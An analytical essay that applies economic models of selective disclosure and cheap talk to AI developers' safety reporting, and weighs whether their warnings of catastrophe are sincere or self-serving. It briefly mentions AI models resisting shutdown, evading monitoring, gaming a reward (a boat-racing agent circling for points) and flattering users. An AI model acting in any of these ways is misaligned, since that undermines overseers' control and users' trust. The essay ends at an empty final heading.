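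Jung and Kwon developed the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). The result is partial disclosure, in which managers release good news and withhold bad news.

AI developers benefit when outsiders can't tell why a risk goes unreported. If a company hasn't reported whether its model resists being shut down, it may have run the test and disliked the result, or it may never have run the test. Failing to test is also a concern, but it isn't concealment, so critics who don't know which happened can't fairly accuse the company of hiding a result.

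### A worked example

Suppose that the risk from a new model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so a sensible estimate before any news is 0.5. With probability *q*, the developer holds a test result that reveals the risk exactly. It can publish the result or say nothing, but it can't falsify it. The developer wants the public's estimate to be as low as possible. Smith's slides cover the reverse case, in which managers want investors' estimate to be high.

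The developer will publish results below some cutoff *t* and hide the rest. An audience that understands this knows that silence can arise in two ways:

- The developer has no result. This happens with probability 1 − *q*, and the average risk is then 0.5.
- The developer is hiding a result above *t*. This happens with probability *q*(1 − *t*), and the average risk is then (1 + *t*)/2.

The audience's best estimate after silence is the average of these two cases, weighted by their probabilities, which simplifies to (1 − *qt*²) / (2(1 − *qt*)). At the cutoff, the developer must be indifferent between publishing *t* and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. That condition gives *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

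*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

If *q* is 0.75, *t* is 2/3. The developer hides the worst third of its results, and a wary audience takes silence to mean a risk of 2/3. When the developer is silent, it is hiding a result half the time and has none to report the other half. The table shows how these figures change as the audience becomes surer that the developer has evidence.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Results it hides, and how a wary audience reads silence | Share of silences that conceal a result |
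|---|---|---|
| 25% | Hides those above 0.54; silence read as 0.54 | 13% |
| 50% | Hides those above 0.59; silence read as 0.59 | 29% |
| 75% | Hides those above 0.67; silence read as 0.67 | 50% |
| 90% | Hides those above 0.76; silence read as 0.76 | 68% |
| 99% | Hides those above 0.91; silence read as 0.91 | 90% |

Unravelling, in which the developer hides nothing, happens only when the audience is certain that the developer has a result. If the audience is 99 percent sure, the developer still hides the worst 9 percent of results.

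The wary audience's estimates are right on average but often wrong in individual cases. When *q* is 0.75, the audience estimates 0.67 for a developer hiding a result of 0.95, which is too favorable. It also estimates 0.67 for a developer that has no result, when 0.5 would be fair.

An unwary audience does worse if it assumes that a silent developer has no new results and keeps its estimate at 0.5. The developer can then hide every result above 0.5. It stays silent 62.5 percent of the time, and the true risk in those cases averages 0.65. Over many such cases, the audience's estimates average about 0.41 while the true risks average 0.5, even though every result the developer published was accurate.

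The developer may want a second risk, with the same spread of values and the same chance of a test result, to look large, so it hides low results. If the audience is wary, the developer hides results below 1/3, and the audience takes silence to mean 1/3. If the audience is unwary, the developer hides results below 0.5, and the true average when the developer is silent is 0.35. The unwary audience's estimates average about 0.41 for the first risk and 0.59 for the second, although the two are equally serious on average.

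The published results look even more lopsided. Those that reach the unwary audience average 0.25 for the first risk and 0.75 for the second, so someone who relied on them alone would think the second risk was three times as large. But the developer publishes equally often on both, so an observer who only counted mentions of each risk would find no asymmetry.

A developer could produce the same record without deliberately hiding anything. Its staff might examine unwelcome results more strictly and sincerely set them aside as flawed, as Kunda's review of motivated reasoning suggests. The arithmetic depends on which results the developer publishes, whatever the staff believed when they chose them.

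### Do people discount silence enough?

Experiments can test whether real audiences are more like the wary one or the unwary one. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what the senders withheld.

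The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average they expected correctly. They succeeded because receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Dye's explanation can't account for this, because the senders always had the information.

Receivers in the game probably had an easier task than readers of a company's safety page. They knew what the information was about and that somebody was choosing whether to show it to them, while readers of a safety page may not notice that anything is missing. Journalists and rival researchers may be more suspicious than the receivers were, but they are a small part of the public.

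Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not skeptical enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback. Buyers of many ordinary products do get feedback. A customer who buys several unlabelled bottles of bad wine, for example, learns what a missing label tends to mean. People can't learn about catastrophic risk this way because they can't experience extinction repeatedly, and silence about a danger that has not yet materialised can go uncorrected for years.

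A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, one way to do this would be a fixed list of tests where each developer gives its result or states that it didn't run the test. Readers would notice a blank entry on the list more easily than a test left out of a developer's own report.

### Claims that nobody can check

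The argument so far applies to speakers who can hide the truth but not misstate it. In many claims about catastrophic risk, speakers can also misstate it. If a chief executive says he puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, no test can show that he privately believes it is 2 or 30 percent. Economists call such statements cheap talk, which means messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify.

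Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), the standard analysis, showed that cheap talk can convey information when the speaker's and listener's interests are close, but only in coarse terms. Suppose again that a risk lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an accurate estimate, and the developer, which knows the risk, wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low. If the listener believed precise figures, the developer would always understate the risk, so the listener can't take such figures at face value.

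The developer can still credibly distinguish "low" from "high". In the most informative arrangement, it says "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for the rest, and the listener estimates the midpoint of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer that knows the risk is exactly 0.7 would like the listener to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when the risk is above 0.7, because that word produces the estimate closer to the one it wants.

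As the developer's preferred distortion grows, "low" covers more of the range. Once the distortion reaches a quarter of the range, the listener learns nothing. A listener also learns nothing from a developer that always wants the lowest possible estimate, because that developer would say "low" whatever it knew.

This matters most for structural risk. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful advice on pathogens and, to some extent, whether it evades monitoring. It can't run a comparable test of how its race with competitors will affect everyone's caution, so readers mostly can't verify what a developer says on that subject. They have to judge a statement by how far the developer's interests differ from theirs, and by whether the developer acts in ways that would make little sense if the statement were false.

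### Costly signals

Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements, but he notes that many other studies treat announcements as credible only when costly signals accompany them. Michael Spence introduced the idea in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using education as his example. Employers in his model can't see how productive an applicant is, but they would pay a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker only 0.5.

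Suppose employers pay the higher wage to anyone with 1.5 units of education. The more productive worker gains 1 by spending 0.75, so he gets the education. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't. Employers can therefore tell who is productive from a degree, even if the students learned nothing useful.

Education works as a signal because it costs the two workers different amounts. If it cost both of them 0.5 a unit, both would get the degree and employers would learn nothing from it. So when a rich AI company pauses a project or spends heavily on safety, the amount it gives up is poor evidence of sincerity by itself. The step is better evidence if a company that didn't believe in the danger would not have found it worth taking.

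Warranties are another way to make a claim credible. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. A client can assess that fee more easily than an account of all the lawyer's previous cases. In Spence's argument, the audience needs to know from experience how the signal relates to quality, but Grossman's buyer does not. The buyer reasons that a seller who refuses to offer a full warranty must expect to gain from the refusal, at the buyer's expense.

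An AI developer could accept full liability for any harm its model caused. This promise would be informative about the risk of moderate accidents, but much less so about the risk of catastrophes. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, in which case the company could pay for only part of it, and after human extinction nobody could collect.

### Where the models fit AI developers badly

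In the worked example, chance determines whether the developer has a result, but real developers choose which tests to run. A company that expects an unwelcome answer can avoid the test and then truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. It gains the same advantages as a company that stays silent about a bad result, but an investigator who later searched its files would find no suppressed result.

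The freedom to stay silent can also affect what companies build. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) describes someone choosing between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. Observers can't see his choice, and he may or may not have evidence of the project's value. If they expect the safe project, they take silence to mean a value of 4, so he does better by gambling, since with evidence he can reveal a 6 or hide a 0. When his chance of having evidence is at most even, the gamble is the only stable outcome. Observers come to expect it, and he averages 3 instead of 4.

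The incentive changes when a challenger can also reveal the outcome. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the decision-maker takes too much risk if he has better access to the evidence than the challenger, too little if he has worse access, and the efficient amount if their access is equal. Outside testers and journalists have a role similar to the challenger's for AI developers. They usually know far less than the developer, so on this account developers would be biased towards taking too much risk.

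In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye showed that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A public register of tests could therefore make developers more forthcoming, even if it left out the results.

Another assumption in the models is that the audience knows which question to ask. Grossman acknowledged that a disclosure law seems useful when a product's qualities are so vague that buyers don't know what to ask about. Someone who has never heard of loss-of-control risk can't conclude anything from a company's silence about it. But Grossman also warned that broad disclosure laws push sellers to list everything, until the important facts are hard to find, which may be true of the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus.

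Disclosure also has drawbacks, contrary to what the unravelling argument requires. Smith explains that a firm may have to pay to produce or verify information, or may help its competitors by releasing it. AI developers have a further reason for caution, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. Suppose that everyone knows the developer in the example has a result, but publishing it hurts the developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in the public's estimate would. The developer then hides results above 0.8, and a wary audience sets its estimate at 0.9 when it hears nothing. The developer now has a legitimate reason for some of its silence, but the audience still can't see the worst fifth of the results.

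Legal duties to disclose reduce silence but don't end it. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms with such a duty still weigh the costs of complying against the penalties for getting caught. Franke and Simons (2023) studied rules that compel only firms with bad values to disclose. Under these rules, the worst firms report because they have to, the best report voluntarily, and those in the middle stay silent. A rule that made developers report only results past a danger threshold could likewise leave results just below it unpublished.

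*Not Only What But also When* extends the model to two periods and two pieces of information, with drug trials as an example. A manager deciding whether to release one result has to consider that he may soon have another. AI developers are in this position almost constantly because they test successive versions of an AI model, so a developer that holds back a result today may only be waiting for the next one.

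The models' simplest assumption, that the speaker only wants the audience to think well of what he is selling, may be their least realistic. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. AI developers also publish alarming results about their own AI systems. They may do so for the same reasons or because they think the public ought to know, but alarming results may also help a company that wants its technology to seem powerful.

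## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them?

In standard models of disclosure, sellers prefer to hide bad news. That assumption fails if AI developers gain by frightening people, in which case their warnings deserve as much suspicion as their silence. Critics have suggested that a warning might advertise the product, bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, distract people from present harms, protect the company from later blame or attract staff. The people issuing the warnings may also simply believe them. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different patterns of emphasis, which outsiders can compare with what companies stress.

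### What each explanation predicts

The advertising theory is often called "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Richard Seymour quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel first used the term for outside critics who took inventors' boasts at face value and turned them into nightmare scenarios. VICE's *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* (2023), a podcast with Vinsel as guest, applied it to AI three weeks after the extinction statement. If warnings are advertising, we would expect a company to stress dangers that only a very capable system could pose, such as escaping human control, and to say much less about faults that make its product look stupid, such as inventing facts.

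Another theory is that companies warn of catastrophe to encourage rules that hurt their rivals. It draws on *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), in which Yandle recalled his surprise, as an economist reviewing US regulations, that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors to their illegal alcohol sales. In the AI version, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists, and large developers that can afford to comply with the rules are the bootleggers. If the theory is right, such a developer would stress what could happen if powerful models fell into careless or hostile hands. It would avoid discussing concentrated power, because rules that drive out competitors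 would concentrate power further.

According to the distraction theory, talk of future extinction draws attention away from harms that companies cause now. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collected claims of this kind, including claims that companies avoid questions about copyright and surveillance. If the theory is right, companies should emphasize remote dangers, most obviously loss of control, and say little about bias or lost jobs.

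A company worried about later blame would want a record of having warned about everything, especially disasters that a terrorist or a reckless rival would cause. It would say less about the risks it chose to accept. A company recruiting researchers would present loss of control as a hard problem that talented people can help solve, and would play down the possibility that joining the company speeds up the race.

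A sincere speaker should stress whatever their evidence supports, even when it is bad for business, and should change emphasis when the evidence changes.

| Explanation | Risks the company should stress | Risks it should play down | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Loss of control, and misuse that needs a very capable model | Faults that make the product look weak | Warnings that lower trust or demand |
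| Rules that burden rivals | Misuse of models from careless or unknown developers | Concentration of power | Support for rules that spare small rivals |
| Distraction | Remote dangers, above all loss of control | Harms that are happening now | Frequent, specific warnings about present harms |
| Protection from blame | Every risk, especially those that others would cause | Dangers the company chose to accept | Admissions that could help someone sue it |
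| Recruitment | Loss of control as a solvable research problem | The company's own part in the race | Warnings that drive staff away |
| Sincere belief | Whatever the speaker's evidence supports | Whatever the speaker thinks unlikely | Emphasis that follows interest when evidence points elsewhere |

Most of these explanations predict that a company will talk about loss of control, so its emphasis on that subject is weak evidence of its motives. The subjects it omits are better evidence, because a company that only wants to attract staff or win favourable rules has no reason to dwell on its own part in the AI race or its own growing power. One that is sincerely worried might discuss both.

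### Fear as advertising

The theory that these warnings are advertising regained attention in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning about extinction. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026) replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the fear could be both real and good marketing. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were each considering a stock-market listing at around a trillion dollars, and that a technology that could end civilization sounds worth that much.

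Neither Serazio nor Seymour accuses the speakers of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade above 10 percent. Serazio says that such warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not". Both are making a claim about how warnings affect an audience, so evidence that the speakers are sincere can't refute it.

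In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, for example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) says that the company's new model, Sonnet 4.5, is "excellent at coding", and then that it sometimes seems to be aware that it is a tool. He compares AI to a pile of clothes on a chair that a frightened child takes for a monster, except that this pile "is beginning to move". The passage could attract investors and alarm legislators. But anyone who sincerely believed that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable would also have to mention both the capability and the danger, so the passage is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest.

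Television commercials are better evidence of what AI companies think will sell their products, because the companies pay for every second. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found that they emphasized empowerment and efficiency, with examples such as help organizing a book club. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would presumably use it in these commercials. A fear-based pitch would therefore have to be aimed mainly at investors, large corporate customers and the press.

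Parmy Olson argues in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that warnings of catastrophe can serve as marketing. In 2019 OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway, and the main result was more curiosity about the company. Olson sees a similar tactic in Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model to selected companies, though she concedes that outsiders can't judge Anthropic's warning about the model without access to it. She also observes that executives have shifted from warning about extinction to warning about jobs and cybersecurity. Marketing can explain the shift, because companies pay for labour and for protection against hackers but can't buy protection against extinction from a software firm. Better evidence about the risks to jobs and cybersecurity could explain it too.

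A freelance journalist disputed the theory in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024. If fear of extinction raised the value of technology companies, he argued, their chief executives should have been spreading it. He reviewed the leaders of the largest technology firms and found that Elon Musk was the only one then in office who said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value had meanwhile grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the journalist cites, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies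 like Facebook would do harm.

This shows that a technology company can prosper without stoking fear, and that at least one chief executive thought fear was bad for business. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon already made large profits from other products, and Nvidia can sell chips to whichever developer is ahead. A young developer that needs billions from investors depends much more on people believing that AI will transform the world. The companies that warn most are also the ones that most need people to believe this, as the advertising theory predicts. But several of them were founded by people who worried about AI, which would produce the same pattern.

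Warnings may also make AI unpopular. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. Most of that rise came around the time of ChatGPT's release, and concern then levelled off while executives continued to give warnings, so it would be rash to attribute the rise to them. But Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular", and if the warnings are a sales pitch, they harm the companies when they add to voters' dislike of the product.

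Direct tests of whether a developer's warning makes its technology seem more capable, its managers more trustworthy or its shares more valuable are hard to find. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the nearest experiment, in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tends to flatter its users. People who saw a banner disclosing the flattery trusted the system's performance slightly less than people who saw no banner, by 0.11 standard deviations. The most severe banner also lowered their rating of its answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. A banner disclosing only that they were talking to an AI had no clear effect. The specific warnings therefore hurt the product slightly, contrary to the theory that warnings act as advertising. However, that theory concerns dangers that make a product seem powerful, and flattery is a flaw that doesn't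 suggest power.

The stock-market evidence is also indirect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading AI models and found that shares of the US companies most exposed to AI did better around those dates than shares of the least exposed. Investors evidently react to new capabilities, but developers often publish their warnings along with the model, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by the kind of AI risk they covered and tested whether companies' exposure to each kind of news was related to their stock returns. The relationship differed clearly between kinds of risk. But the articles ran from 2016 to 2025, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, and most news about AI risk does not come from developers.

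A simple experiment would help show whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them. Researchers could give investors identical descriptions of a model, add the developer's warning to half of the descriptions, and ask all the investors what they think the company is worth.

### Admitting bad news first

Even if a warning didn't make a company's product seem powerful, it could help the company by making its other statements more believable. Olson suggests this when she cites studies going back to the 1940s on speakers who admit weaknesses in their own arguments.

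The classic study comparing one-sided and two-sided arguments is in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), by Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield. In early 1945 they played US soldiers a talk arguing that the war against Japan would be a long one. Some soldiers heard only the arguments for this view, and others also heard the arguments against it. Overall the two versions worked about equally well. The two-sided talk worked better with soldiers who initially disagreed and with those who had finished high school, while the one-sided talk worked better with soldiers who already agreed.

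Daniel O'Keefe combined about a hundred later studies in "How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages" (1999). Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that did not answer the objection were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, though in consumer advertising they made the advertiser more credible.

Developers often propose remedies alongside their warnings. Olson describes a 13-page OpenAI paper from April 2026 that paired the threat to jobs with proposals such as a public wealth fund and taxes on robots. Based on O'Keefe's findings, this should be more persuasive than a bare prediction of mass unemployment, which might still earn trust but probably wouldn't bring people over to the company's side.

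Psychologists have also studied "stealing thunder", which means disclosing damaging facts about oneself before an opponent can. In mock trials run by Kipling Williams and colleagues (1993), damaging evidence did less harm to a side whose own lawyer had revealed it first. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated an organization as more credible, and its crisis as less serious, when the organization announced the crisis itself than when they heard about it from somebody else.

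These results apply best when a developer reports its own security breach or bad test result. They apply less well to a general statement that AI might kill everyone, because the developer admits nothing about its own conduct and no opponent was about to reveal the claim. The benefit may also be fragile, since Lara Dolnik and colleagues (2003) found that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors it was a tactic. Critics who call every warning a marketing trick may therefore be removing whatever credibility the warnings, including honest ones, had earned.

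### Rules that burden rivals

The best-known accusation that a developer uses fear to shape regulation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI. On 14 October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

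He was replying to a post by Clark that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei published a longer defence. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

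The exemption is evidence against the accusation, although Amodei overstated it when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies. Its ban on misleading statements also covers smaller frontier developers. His point about customers is weaker, because a startup that trains its own large model competes with Anthropic, unlike one that builds an app on Claude. Such a startup would probably pass $500 million in revenue at about the time it became a serious competitor.

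Anthropic's other proposals are easier to reconcile with self-interest. When other companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei denied that he wanted to ban such models. Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models* quotes his alternative, "mandatory safety testing" for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted the government to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of an existing one. Both measures have a safety rationale, but they would also burden companies that offer cheaper substitutes for Claude.

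Regulatory capture explains little about Google, OpenAI and Meta. Companies that issued warnings in order to capture regulation should have welcomed safety laws, but all three opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with binding safety requirements, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The theory might fit Anthropic, but even Anthropic doesn't follow the predicted pattern closely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names AI companies among the actors that could use the technology to seize power, a subject that a company seeking protection from competitors would do better to avoid.

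Yandle's theory also doesn't establish whether the rules are good. The bootleggers' Sunday profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. A safety law could burden small developers and still prevent a catastrophe, and legislators would have to weigh those effects regardless of why Anthropic supported it.

### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies invented a defence of their own, which is to advertise a future danger so large that present ones seem minor. Tobacco companies, by contrast, answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry minimized the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, relies mostly on timing as evidence. European Commission documents from 2021 listed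 proven harms such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that US companies had written. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This sequence shows that the companies' language reached the top of the Commission, but not that it displaced other concerns. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on discriminatory uses of AI and added duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story's power and used it.

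In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in three online survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

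The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers worried that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third study included all three measures.

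The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, and the adjusted P-values account for the false positives that so many tests would produce. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
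| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
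| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the Study 2 result suggests that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. The headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not appear in the larger third study. In Study 1 the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, which fits the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Advocates who test their messages have noticed something similar. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms such as lost jobs.

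The results on capability are also relevant to criti-hype. Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in Study 1 more capable of causing immediate harms too. The results don't show whether it would also make them think AI better at answering emails, as Serazio's argument requires. Participants also read news headlines, rather than statements by a company with something to sell.

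Hoes and Gilardi's findings are strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make individuals forget about bias or job losses. They are less informative about institutions, because a person can raise their ratings of two risks at once, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A study of committee hearings or research grants before and after May 2023 would test that argument more directly than a survey can.

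The companies' own statements don't fit the distraction theory well either. Olson reports Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which draws attention to job losses. In the essay whose language annoyed Sacks, Clark asked experts to spend less time talking about cyberweapons and bioweapons and more time listening to what worries the public. He invited people to force companies like his to share employment data and monitor for harm to children. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds strong concern in corporate communications about immediate harms that could damage a company's brand. It also questions the claim that talk of extinction draws investment into AI. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk.

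### Protection from blame, and recruitment

A warning protects a company best when it reduces the company's legal liability. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, US companies get some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong if they include "meaningful cautionary statements" with them. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, where liability for omissions already encourages companies to list every danger. Neither rule explains why executives bring up the same dangers voluntarily in interviews, where silence would usually be safer.

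An interview or essay about extinction gives a company little legal protection. Product liability law can protect a manufacturer that tells users how to avoid a danger, but users can't avoid human extinction by using a chatbot differently. The warning may help someone suing the company, since it shows that managers foresaw the harm. It could still protect the managers' reputations. Tobacco and oil companies are notorious partly because they hid dangers they knew their products posed, and an executive who knows that history might prefer to warn the public early. There is no good way to distinguish this motive from honesty, because both lead to the same warnings.

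There is better historical evidence that the warnings help companies recruit. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. The argument was that conscientious people should build the technology before others did, and it gave worried researchers a reason to join a developer instead of opposing one. In late 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter said companies no longer needed such fears to attract engineers or investors. The fears can also lead staff to quit, as Coxon's resignation shows.

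*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a criticism of this appeal by the safety commentator Liron Shapira. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but objects that the company, by treating safety as a problem it can manage while it builds AI, makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. The appeal leaves out the company's own effect on the race. The recruitment theory predicts this omission, since thinking about that effect could discourage worried applicants. But employees who sincerely believe that their presence makes the race safer would leave it out too.

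### Sincere belief

Several founders expressed their fears long before they had anything to sell. OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020, but Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before the company existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Clark recalls that he and Amodei published a post at OpenAI in December 2016 about an AI system trained to play a boat-racing video game. It learned to score more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets, even though the boat kept catching fire and never finished the race. According to Clark, Amodei was delighted because "it explains the safety problem".

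These early statements make it hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell chatbots, but the speakers may still have had something to gain from warning about it. Altman was soon raising money for a new laboratory whose purpose was to make AI safe, and a frightening future was a good argument for funding it. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter argued that Altman's record looks like that of someone who used the risk to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety became expensive. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this could have happened, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

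In *Dear AI Companies*, a 2026 post, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that there is no innocent explanation for AI companies' warnings of catastrophe. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He says companies that really believe their products could destroy humanity should stop making them at once and try to stop everyone else, while companies that don't believe it are frightening millions of people for profit. He calls the practice "doom trolling".

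The comparison fails because Ford could prevent the fires by no longer making its trucks, whereas an AI developer that stopped could still see its rivals build the system it feared. An executive might therefore sincerely conclude that continuing was less dangerous than stopping. Newport is right to be suspicious of that conclusion, since it is very convenient for the executive, but he is wrong that anyone who issues these warnings without immediately halting work must be cynical.

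People who have met the executives tend to think they are sincere. Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor with long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". An employee at one of the leading companies told The Obsolete Newsletter that founders' fear of extinction was "usually" genuine. This testimony deserves some weight, but journalists depend on access to executives and the employee was anonymous.

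Between 2023 and 2025, as OpenAI became more valuable, Altman's warnings grew milder, and in October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. That counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising, which predicts louder warnings as more money is at stake. It suggests that alarming people becomes worse for business as a company grows, unless the two men had become less worried. The warnings returned in 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares, but that year their models also became much more capable and were involved in security incidents serious enough to draw subpoenas. Because the commercial interest and the evidence of danger changed together, the timing does not show which one prompted the warnings.

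## Counting which risks companies mention

The theories about why developers warn of catastrophe differ mostly in which risks they predict a company will leave out. Content analysis is a more reliable way to test these predictions than a few famous quotations, because people remember the alarming quotations, and quotations can't show which risks a company left out. In content analysis, researchers code texts by fixed written rules, so that they can count what the texts contain and other coders can repeat the count.

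### From texts to counts

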